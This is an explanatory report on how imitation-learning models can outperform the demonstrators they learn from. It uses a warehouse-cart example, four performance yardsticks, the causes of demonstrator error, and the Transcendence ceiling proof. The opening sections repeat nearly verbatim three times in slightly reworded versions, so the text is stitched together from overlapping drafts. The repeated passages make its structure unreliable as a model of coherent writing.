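# How imitation learners can outperform the demonstrators they learn from

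## What it means to outperform a demonstrator

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model, the imitator, learns a behavior from recordings of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator may be a person steering a robot arm, a chess player, a driver, or another program. Engineers use imitation when they can show what they want more easily than they can write it down. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving system that learned by mimicking human drivers, because good driving is hard to state as a formula.

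Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitators are generally designed to reproduce the expert's behavior, not to surpass it. In this literature, "expert" means any demonstrator, even quite a bad one. Yet imitators sometimes score higher than their demonstrators. How surprising that is depends on which score we compare them with, why the demonstrators fell short, and what information the imitator had besides the demonstrators' actions.

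### A cart in a warehouse

Suppose a cart has to bring a parcel to a loading dock. The floor is a grid, and each run starts on a random square. At every step the driver moves the cart one square north, south, east or west. Each move subtracts one point and reaching the dock adds 100, so a run that reaches the dock in 20 moves scores 80 points.

The cart's position is the situation, called the state in technical papers, and a move is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a|s)$. The minus-ones and the 100 are rewards. One run from start to dock is an episode, and its total reward is its return. A demonstration is a recorded episode of a demonstrator's behavior. It usually contains both situations and actions, though some datasets, such as video, contain only the situations.

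Starting squares vary and policies may involve chance, so one judges a policy by its average return over many episodes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is an episode produced by following $\pi$, $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In the warehouse $\gamma$ is simply 1.

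The plainest way to imitate is behavioral cloning, which treats the whole matter as prediction. Given the recorded pairs of situation and action, it looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

If the drivers went north in 70 of 100 recorded visits to a square and east in the other 30, the policy that solves this equation goes north with probability 0.7 and east with probability 0.3. The equation doesn't include points, so the policy keeps these probabilities even if east is a much shorter route.

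Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can then optimize that reward. The result may still not surpass a clumsy demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that the usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator appears nearly optimal. If a driver makes a detour out of habit, for example, these methods infer a reward that favors the detour.

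Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of recordings, but it differs from imitation in having access to the reward for each step, as Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) note in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. It must find the best policy it can from those recordings, without new trials. An older name is "batch" reinforcement learning, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids because the term can also cover methods that keep gathering data in batches. While cloning aims to copy the recorded behavior, for Levine and colleagues the whole point of offline reinforcement learning is to find a policy that acts differently, and presumably better.

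### Four yardsticks

Now suppose three drivers each record the same number of runs. Their average returns are 40, 60 and 80, and the best single run scored 95. An imitator trained on all the runs averages 70. Has it outperformed its demonstrators?

Under one of the definitions in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), an imitator outperforms its demonstrators if its expected return exceeds the mean return of the recorded demonstrations. This is the easiest of the usual tests to pass, and the threshold depends on how many runs each demonstrator contributes. Suppose three drivers score 60 on average, and the weakest scores 40. If they all record the same number of runs, the imitator has to score above 60. If the weakest driver records eight of every ten runs and the others record one each, the mean falls to 46, and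 an imitator that scores 50 passes even though it drives worse than two of the three people it learned from.

The 70-point imitator has not beaten the best demonstrator's average, 80. This is the bar that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set in *Transcendence*, whose title is their name for clearing it. With $\hat f$ for the imitator, $f_1, \dots, f_k$ for the demonstrators and $R$ for average reward on the test situations, the condition is

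$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

The chess experiments leave out all players above a chosen rating, then test whether the model's rating exceeds that cap. The condition applies only to the overall average, so an imitator can meet it without beating any demonstrator at that demonstrator's specialty. If each demonstrator is good in one area and poor in the rest, an imitator only needs to be decent in all of them.

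Brown, Goo and Niekum define a separate, seemingly harder test, which compares the learner's average score with the best single demonstration, here 95. That best score partly reflects luck. The 95-point run took five moves, so it began at most five squares from the dock. If a typical start is ten squares away, no policy can average more than 90, and even a flawless imitator would fail the test. The best score also tends to rise as the drivers record more runs, even if none of them improves. The test is fair when every episode starts the same way and nothing is random, because luck then plays no part.

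That leaves the best possible policy, which averages 90 here. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) calls a demonstrator suboptimal if its policy falls short of the maximum attainable reward. In the warehouse, a learner can outperform the best demonstrator by at most ten points, and if the best driver already averaged 90, it couldn't improve on that driver. In practice, people often don't know what the maximum is. The paper mentions autonomous driving as a field with no clearly defined optimal policy.

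The choice of yardstick changes verdicts on real experiments. Brown, Goo and Niekum cloned behavior in seven Atari video games from ten demonstrations per game, and in two simulated walking tasks from one each. A partly trained program had recorded them all. Four of the games show how far the answers can diverge:

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
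| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.75 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,013.75 |

Across the nine tasks, the plain clone beat the average demonstration in three and the best demonstration in one, Q\*bert. I would not draw a strong conclusion from that one win.

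## What it means to outperform a demonstrator

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns a behavior from recordings of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator may be a person steering a robot arm, a chess player, a driver, or another program. The model trained on the recordings is the imitator. Engineers use imitation when the behavior they want is easier to show than to write down. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving system that learned by mimicking human drivers, because good driving is hard to state as a formula.

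Imitation learning usually aims to match the demonstrator, and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) says that it does not in general aim to surpass the expert. (In the literature, "expert" means any demonstrator, even a quite bad one.) Yet imitators do sometimes score higher than the demonstrators they learned from. How surprising this is depends on which demonstrator score is used for the comparison, why the demonstrators fell short, and what information the imitator had besides their actions.

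### A cart in a warehouse

Suppose a driver has to bring a parcel to a loading dock by cart. The floor is a grid of squares, and each run starts on a random square. The driver moves the cart one square at a time, north, south, east or west. The driver loses one point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the dock, so a run that gets there in 20 moves scores 80.

The cart's position is the situation, which technical papers call the state, and a move is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The minus-ones and the 100 are rewards. One run from start to dock is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. A demonstration is one recorded episode of a demonstrator's behavior. It usually contains situations and actions, though some datasets, such as video, record only the situations.

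Starting squares vary and policies may involve chance, so one judges a policy by its average return over many episodes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is an episode that results from following $\pi$, $r$ is the reward at each step, $H$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In the warehouse $\gamma$ is simply 1.

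The plainest way to imitate is behavioral cloning, which treats the whole matter as prediction. Given the recorded pairs of situation and action, it looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

If the drivers went north in 70 of 100 recorded visits to a square and east in the other 30, the policy that solves this equation goes north with probability 0.7 and east with probability 0.3. The equation doesn't include points, so the clone will still go north seven times in ten even if east is a much shorter route.

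Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same recordings and infers the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error against a reward, can then optimize that inferred reward. This can fail to improve on a clumsy demonstrator because, as Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, the usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator appears nearly optimal. If a driver makes a detour out of habit, for example, the inferred reward will favor the detour.

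Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of recordings, but each step comes with its reward. This access to the reward separates it from imitation, as Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) note in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. The method has to find the best policy it can from the recordings, without new trials. An older name is "batch" reinforcement learning, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids because the term can also cover methods that keep gathering data in batches. For Levine and colleagues, the whole point is to learn a policy that does something different from the recorded behavior, and presumably better, whereas cloning has no such aim.

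### Four yardsticks

Suppose three drivers each record the same number of runs. Their average returns are 40, 60 and 80, and the best single run scored 95. An imitator trained on all the runs averages 70. It has outperformed the drivers' overall average of 60, but not the best driver or the best run.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives one definition under which an imitator succeeds if its expected return exceeds the mean return of the recorded demonstrations. This is a fairly easy test, and the score needed to pass depends on how many demonstrations each person recorded. Suppose an imitator learns from three drivers, one who scores 40 and two who average 70. If they all record the same number of runs, the mean is 60, and the imitator has to beat that. If the 40-point driver records eight runs in every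 ten and the others one each, the mean falls to 46, and an imitator that scores 50 would pass while driving worse than two of the three people it learned from.

The 70-point imitator has not beaten the best demonstrator's average, 80. This is the bar that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set in *Transcendence*, whose title is their name for clearing it. With $\hat f$ for the imitator, $f_1, \dots, f_k$ for the demonstrators and $R$ for average reward on the test situations, the condition is

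$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

The chess experiments exclude all players above a chosen rating, then test whether the model's own rating exceeds that cap. The condition for outperforming is based on one overall average, so an imitator can meet it without beating any demonstrator at that demonstrator's specialty. If each demonstrator is good in one area and poor in the rest, an imitator only needs to be decent in all of them.

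Brown and colleagues define a separate, seemingly harder test, which compares the learner's average score with the best single demonstration, here 95. The best score depends partly on luck. The 95-point run took five moves, so it began at most five squares from the dock. If starts are ten moves away on average, no policy can average more than 90, and even a flawless imitator would fail. The best score also tends to rise as the drivers record more runs, even if none of them improves. The test is fair when every episode starts the same way and nothing is random, because luck then can't affect the scores.

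That leaves the best possible policy, which averages 90 in the warehouse. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines a demonstrator as suboptimal if its policy falls short of the maximum attainable reward. A learner can beat the best demonstrator by at most the difference between that demonstrator's average and this maximum. In the warehouse the difference is ten points, and it would be zero if the best driver already averaged 90. In practice people often don't know the maximum. The paper mentions autonomous driving as a field with no clearly defined optimal policy.

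The choice of yardstick changes the verdict on real experiments. Brown and colleagues cloned the behavior of partly trained programs in seven Atari video games and two simulated locomotion tasks. Four of the games show how far the answers can diverge:

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.75 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 |
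| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,013.75 |

Across the nine tasks, the plain clone beat the average demonstration on three and the best demonstration on one, Q\*bert. The Q\*bert win is weak evidence because the reported score is the best of three training runs and the scores had a standard deviation of 721.

The choice of which demonstration to compare against also matters for a learner with far more information. The learner in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) used human demonstrations, the game's reward and its own play. It beat the worst demonstration in 29 of 42 games and the best in only 14.

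All these tests reduce performance to a single number. Shah and colleagues instead compare the imitator with each demonstration separately, on several costs at once. In their lunar-lander example, a landing that is both closer to the pad and steadier than the demonstrated one is better no matter how the demonstrator weighs precision against smoothness. An imitator that only beats the demonstrations on average may still do worse than some of them.

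### Why demonstrations fall short

A driver who averages 80 when 90 is possible may know the way but occasionally press the wrong key. Zhang and colleagues model such a demonstrator as picking an option at random with some probability $\rho$ and otherwise picking the best one. Because these mistakes are random, they go in all directions over many visits to the same square.

Systematic mistakes accumulate in one direction. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest path, passes a donut shop and gives in to temptation. Her bias is hyperbolic discounting, which in a simple version divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1+d$. Someone who discounts like this takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, since the latter is worth only \$55 to them now. But they prefer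 \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30, by \$3.44 to \$3.23, and change their mind when the day comes. In one of the paper's cases, an agent eats donuts on two trips out of three, which would wrongly suggest a preference for donuts if we only counted actions, but the inference model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. Settling for "good enough" can also cause systematic mistakes. Shah and colleagues mention a novice pilot who is content with any landing that isn't a crash, however slow or jerky.

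Missing knowledge causes a third kind of error, in which the demonstrator acts sensibly on a mistaken view of the world. Another walker in the same little town may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. Telling him would correct the error, whereas Alice already knows about the donuts. In the data, however, ignorance can look like either of the previous kinds of error. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates experts who each know part of a network of facts and hold false beliefs about the rest. In one experiment, each expert's false beliefs are independent of the others', so they scatter as slips do. The paper then drops that assumption because non-experts often share misconceptions.

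Finally, physical limits can hold demonstrators back. A person may know exactly what to do but lack the precision, reaction time or equipment to do it. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) attributes slow robot demonstrations partly to the mismatch between human and robot bodies and to lag in the remote controls. A clone learns the slowness along with the skill. *SAIL* (Arachchige and colleagues, 2025) describes existing imitation policies as confined to the speed of their demonstrations, and presents a system that ran up to 3.2 times faster than that on real robots. Demonstrations can be slower than the task requires. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the paths of a set of cup-stacking demonstrations, retimed them to the pace of the quickest quarter, and added a controller that keeps the robot within its own limits. The robot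 then stacked the cups in 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 for the default policy, and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. The robot can also be more limited than the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that a surgeon's hands can make movements that a surgical robot cannot copy.

### What the imitator has besides actions

Suppose an imitator in the warehouse averages 85, five points above the best driver. The meaning of that result depends on the information that came with the recordings.

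If the imitator sees only actions, it has no labels showing which runs are better. It can improve on the demonstrators only by using regularities in their behavior, together with some assumption about how they err. A result of 85 would be most striking in this case.

Names show which runs came from the same driver, so a model can learn three separate policies instead of one blend. The names alone are not enough to identify the good drivers. Reproducing the best driver's policy yields about 80, and reaching 85 requires something more, such as working out which driver is good in which part of the building.

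If every recording includes its return, the bad runs can be discarded before training, so a score of 85 may mean only that the imitator copied people's better runs. Rewards at every step give more information because they help locate the move that spoiled an otherwise good run.

A ranking gives the order of the runs without the distances between them. The ranking method of Brown and colleagues requires only such an order, and the learner still has to infer why one run is better than another. An 85 reached this way suggests that it inferred something about the goal which carries beyond the examples. Other signals of quality are in use too: *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026)

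## What it means to outperform a demonstrator

In imitation learning, a machine learning model, called the imitator, learns a behavior from recordings of a demonstrator. The demonstrator can be a person, such as a chess player, a driver or someone steering a robot arm, or it can be another program. Engineers use imitation when they can show what they want more easily than they can write it down. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of driving, which is hard to state as a formula but which ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988, learned by mimicking human drivers.

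Imitation learning usually aims to match the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, say that it does not generally aim to surpass the "expert", which is the literature's word for any demonstrator, including quite bad ones. Yet imitators sometimes score higher than their demonstrators. How surprising this is depends on which demonstrator score is used for comparison, why the demonstrators fell short, and what information the imitator had besides their actions.

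### A cart in a warehouse

Suppose a cart has to bring a parcel to a loading dock. The floor is a grid of squares, and each run starts on a random square. At every step the driver moves the cart one square north, south, east or west. Each move subtracts one point and arrival adds 100, so a run of 20 moves ends with 80 points.

The cart's position is the state, and a move is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$. The minus-ones and the 100 are rewards. One run from start to dock is an episode, and its total reward is called the return. A demonstration is a recorded episode of a demonstrator's behavior. It usually contains states and actions, though some demonstrations, such as videos, show only where the demonstrator went.

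Starting squares vary and policies may involve chance, so one judges a policy by its average return over many episodes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is an episode that results from following $\pi$, $r$ is the reward at each step, $H$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In the warehouse $\gamma$ is simply 1.

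The plainest way to imitate is behavioral cloning, which treats the whole matter as prediction. Given the recorded pairs of situation and action, it looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

If the drivers went north in 70 of 100 recorded visits to a square and east in the other 30, the policy that solves this equation goes north with probability 0.7 and east with probability 0.3. The formula doesn't include points, so these probabilities stay the same even if going east is much shorter.

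Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same recordings and infers the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error against a reward, can then optimize the inferred one. This may not improve on a clumsy demonstrator, because the usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator appears nearly optimal, as Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. If a driver makes a detour out of habit, for example, these methods infer a reward that favors the detour.

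Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of recordings, but each step includes its reward. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) note in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* that access to the reward distinguishes it from imitation. The method has to find the best policy it can from the recordings, without new trials. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the older name, "batch" reinforcement learning, because it can also cover methods that keep gathering data in batches. For Levine and colleagues, the whole point is to learn a policy that acts differently from the recorded behavior, and presumably better, which cloning does not aim to do.

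### Four yardsticks

Suppose three drivers each record the same number of runs. Their average returns are 40, 60 and 80, and the best single run scores 95. An imitator trained on all the runs averages 70, which is better than the drivers' overall average of 60 but worse than the best driver's average and the best run.

The imitator has beaten the average demonstrator, who scores 60. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) counts this as success under one of its definitions, which requires the imitator's expected return to exceed the mean return of the recorded demonstrations. This test is fairly easy to pass, and the threshold depends on which demonstrations were recorded. If the 40-point driver had recorded eight of every ten runs and the other two drivers one each, the mean would be 46, and an imitator scoring 50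 would pass despite driving worse than two of its three demonstrators.

The 70-point imitator has not beaten the best demonstrator's average, 80. This is the bar that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set in *Transcendence*, whose title is their name for clearing it. With $\hat f$ for the imitator, $f_1, \dots, f_k$ for the demonstrators and $R$ for average reward on the test situations, the condition is

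$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

In the chess experiments, the model trains only on players rated at or below a chosen cap, and the test is whether its own rating exceeds that cap. The condition depends only on overall average performance, so an imitator can meet it without beating any demonstrator at that demonstrator's specialty. If each demonstrator is good in one area and poor in the rest, an imitator can meet the condition by being decent in every area.

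Brown and colleagues define a separate test that looks harder, in which the learner's average score must beat the best single demonstration, here 95. But the best score partly reflects luck. The 95-point run took five moves, so it began at most five squares from the dock. If starts are ten moves away on average, no policy can average more than 90, and even a flawless imitator would fail. The threshold also tends to rise as the drivers record more runs, even if none of them improves. The test is fair when every episode starts the same way and nothing is random, because luck then plays no part.

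The last benchmark is the best possible policy, which averages 90 in the warehouse example. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines a demonstrator as suboptimal if its policy misses the maximum attainable reward. A learner can outperform the best demonstrator by at most the difference between that demonstrator's reward and the maximum, which is ten points in the warehouse and would be zero if the best driver already averaged 90. In practice, people often don't know the maximum. The paper mentions autonomous driving as a field with no clearly defined optimal policy.

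The choice of yardstick changes the verdict on real experiments. Brown and colleagues cloned the behavior of partly trained programs in seven Atari video games and two simulated locomotion tasks. Four of the games show how far the answers can diverge:

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.75 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 |
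| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,013.75 |

The plain clone beat the average demonstration on three of the nine tasks and the best demonstration on one, Q\*bert. The Q\*bert win is weak evidence because the clone's score is the best of three training runs and the scores had a standard deviation of 721.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) found the same spread in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, with a learner that had far more to learn from. Besides demonstrations, it had the game's reward and could play the game itself. It beat the worst demonstration in 29 of 42 games and the best in only 14.

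All these tests reduce performance to a single number. Shah and colleagues instead compare the imitator with each demonstration on several measures at once. In their lunar-lander example, a landing that is both closer to the pad and steadier than the demonstrated one is better no matter how the demonstrator weighs precision against smoothness. Beating the demonstrations on average doesn't guarantee this for any particular demonstration.

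### Why demonstrations fall short

A driver who averages 80 where 90 is possible may know the way but occasionally press the wrong key. Zhang and colleagues model such a demonstrator as one who picks an option at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise picks the best one. Because the mistakes are random, over many visits to the same square they are in all directions.

Systematic mistakes accumulate in one direction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Alice, who takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and gives in. Her bias is hyperbolic discounting, which in a simple version divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1+d$. Someone who discounts like this takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, since tomorrow's 110 feels like 55. They prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to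 100 in 30, by 3.44 to 3.23, but switch to the 100 when day 30 comes. In one of the paper's cases, an agent eats donuts on two trips out of three, and the inference model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, whereas counting actions would suggest a preference for donuts. Settling for "good enough" can also produce systematic mistakes. Shah and colleagues mention the novice who is content with any lunar landing that isn't a crash, however slow or jerky.

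A demonstrator may also err through missing knowledge, acting sensibly on a wrong picture of the world. A walker in the same little town might head for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. Telling him would correct the error, whereas Alice already knows about the donuts. In the data, ignorance can look like random slips or like a systematic mistake. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) simulates experts who each know part of a network of facts and hold false beliefs about the rest. In one experiment, the experts' false beliefs are independent of one another, so they scatter as random slips do. The paper then drops that assumption because non-experts often share misconceptions.

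The remaining limits are physical. A person may know exactly what to do but lack the precision, reaction time or equipment to do it. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo et al., 2025) attributes slow robot demonstrations partly to the mismatch between human and robot bodies and to lag in the equipment. A clone learns the slowness along with the skill. *SAIL* (Arachchige et al., 2025) describes existing imitation policies as limited to the speed of their demonstrations and presents a system that ran up to 3.2 times faster than its demonstrations on real robots.

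Tasks can often be done faster than the demonstrator does them. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the paths of a set of cup-stacking demonstrations, retimed them to the pace of the quickest quarter, and added a controller that kept the robot within its limits. The robot then stacked the cups in 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 for the default policy, and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. A robot can also be more limited than its demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that a surgeon can make finer movements than a surgical robot can.

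### What the imitator has besides actions

Suppose an imitator in the warehouse averages 85, five points above the best driver. The meaning of that result depends on the information that came with the recordings.

If the imitator sees only actions, nothing marks some runs as better than others. Any improvement has to come from regularities in the behavior and an assumption about how demonstrators err. 85 would be most striking in this case.

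Drivers' names show which runs came from the same driver, but not which drivers are good. With names, a model can learn three separate policies instead of one blend, and a faithful copy of the best one yields about 80. Reaching 85 requires more, such as working out which driver is good in which part of the building.

If every recorded demonstration includes its return, the total reward for that run, the learner can discard the bad runs. It may then beat the demonstrators' average only because it copied their better runs. Rewards at every step are even more useful, because they help locate the move that spoiled an otherwise good run.

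A ranking gives the order of the runs but not how much better one is than another. The method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* needs only this order, and Brown and colleagues stress that the learner still has to infer why one run is better than another. A score of 85 reached this way suggests that the learner inferred something about the goal that holds beyond the examples. Researchers also use other signals of quality. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) lists confidence scores, preference feedback and learned estimates of how valuable an action is.

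The meaning of outperforming a demonstrator changes most when the imitator gets new trials in the environment. An imitator that can drive the cart itself, and collects points for doing so, may find routes that no recording contains. Its score of 85 is then largely due to reinforcement learning, with demonstrations providing a head start, so the more informative comparison is with a learner that had the same trials but no demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make that comparison for their own method, which reached returns up to 130% higher than DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

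Papers differ in what they count as extra information. Brown and colleagues say their *Better-than-Demonstrator* method needs no additional side-information. It uses no true rewards or human rankings, but it does play each Atari game for 50 million frames, during which the imitator finds out what its actions lead to. Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator can outperform a single demonstrator who errs uniformly at random by learning only from that demonstrator's actions, provided it favors the actions it finds most likely. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's claim that going beyond the expert always requires an additional signal is therefore too strong when the errors are random.

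## The argument that an imitator cannot beat its teachers

If a model perfectly copies the three warehouse drivers, who average 40, 60 and 80 points, its carts spread over the floor just as the recorded carts did. It therefore averages 60 points, the mean of the three drivers, provided that each recorded the same number of runs from the same mix of starting squares. It falls short of the best driver because it copies the worst one just as faithfully.

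Many people who say that imitation has a ceiling have something like this argument in mind. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of it as Proposition 1 of *Transcendence*, then show how a model can get past the ceiling. The proof is two lines long, so almost everything interesting about it is in the assumptions.

### Five premises

The setting of the proof comes down to these:

1. The learner sees only situations and actions. It has no scores, names or rankings, and it can't try anything out for itself.
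2. It fits the recordings perfectly, so in each situation it reproduces the demonstrators' average distribution over actions.
3. It acts by drawing each action at random from that distribution, which is called sampling.
4. Whichever situation comes up, every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the recorded action.
5. Quality is a matter of one decision at a time. An action in a situation earns a reward, and nothing carries over to the next decision.

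Zhang and colleagues ensure a perfect fit by assuming that the learner has unlimited data and can choose any function, so a small network or a short training run can't explain the result. They also assume that every possible situation has some chance of appearing in the training data, so the learner never has to guess what to do in a new one.

### The proof

Write $f_i(y|x)$ for the probability that demonstrator $i$ takes action $y$ in situation $x$. With $k$ demonstrators who supply equal shares of the data, the average distribution is

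$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between $\bar f$ and the model, which is the same as maximizing the log-probability of the recorded actions. One part of the cross-entropy is the randomness of $\bar f$, which training can't change. The other part measures the mismatch between $\bar f$ and the model, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible fit is therefore $\hat f = \bar f$.

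The expected reward in a situation is the reward of each action times its probability, added up. This is linear in the probabilities, so the reward of an average distribution is the average of the rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y r(x,y)\,\bar f(y|x)\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the clone cannot outperform its best demonstrator. For example, suppose that going east at a junction earns 1 and going north earns 0. If three demonstrators go east with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the clone goes east with their average probability, 0.6. It therefore earns 0.6 on average, while the best demonstrator earns 0.9.

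By the equation, the clone performs exactly at the mean of its demonstrators, so it can't beat the best one and can tie with it only if all of them are equally good. In practice, the clones trained by Brown and colleagues beat the average demonstration in some tasks and fell short of it in others, although the premises imply a tie in every task.

The proof doesn't require the drivers to supply equal shares of the data. If one driver supplies 80% of the data in every situation, the clone's score is a weighted average of the drivers' scores, which still can't exceed the best driver's score. The bound can fail only when the shares differ between situations. Suppose the warehouse has a north hall and a south hall with the same number of junctions. One driver always turns correctly in the north and always wrongly in the south, while a colleague does the reverse. If a correct turn earns 1 point,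 each driver scores 0.5 overall, and so does a clone trained on equal shares of their data. But if each driver supplies 90% of the recordings in the hall where they turn correctly, the clone turns correctly 90% of the time in both halls and scores 0.9. If each driver instead supplies 90% of the recordings in the hall where they turn wrongly, the clone scores 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues mention that unequal sampling might lift the bound but leave the analysis to later work. Abreu and colleagues took up that analysis the following year.

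### Tasks that take more than one decision

Proposition 1 measures performance on single actions, whereas the chess experiments in the same paper measure it over whole games. An example invented for this report shows that the difference can matter. Suppose a task consists of two choices in a row and gives a reward of 1 only if both are right. Demonstrator A always gets the first choice right and the second wrong, and demonstrator B does the opposite, so neither ever gets a reward.

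A clone trained on the recordings sees only which of the two choices it is facing. Half of the recordings are right at the first choice and half at the second, so the clone gets both right with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. It beats both teachers without learning from scores or using any special method to pick its actions.

The advantage disappears if the clone can remember its first choice. If that choice was right, the clone goes on to copy A, because only A's recordings begin that way, and A always gets the second choice wrong. If the first choice was wrong, the clone copies B, whose correct second choice comes too late to help. The clone therefore scores 0 in both cases.

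Mixing demonstrators in the middle of a task can also do harm. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 if the two choices match, A always goes left twice, and B always goes right twice. Both succeed every time. The clone without a memory goes left-right or right-left in half of its attempts, and those attempts fail.

| Demonstrators | Their scores | Clone without memory | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
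| A right only on the first choice, B only on the second | 0 and 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| A goes left-left, B goes right-right | 1 and 1 | ½ | 1 |

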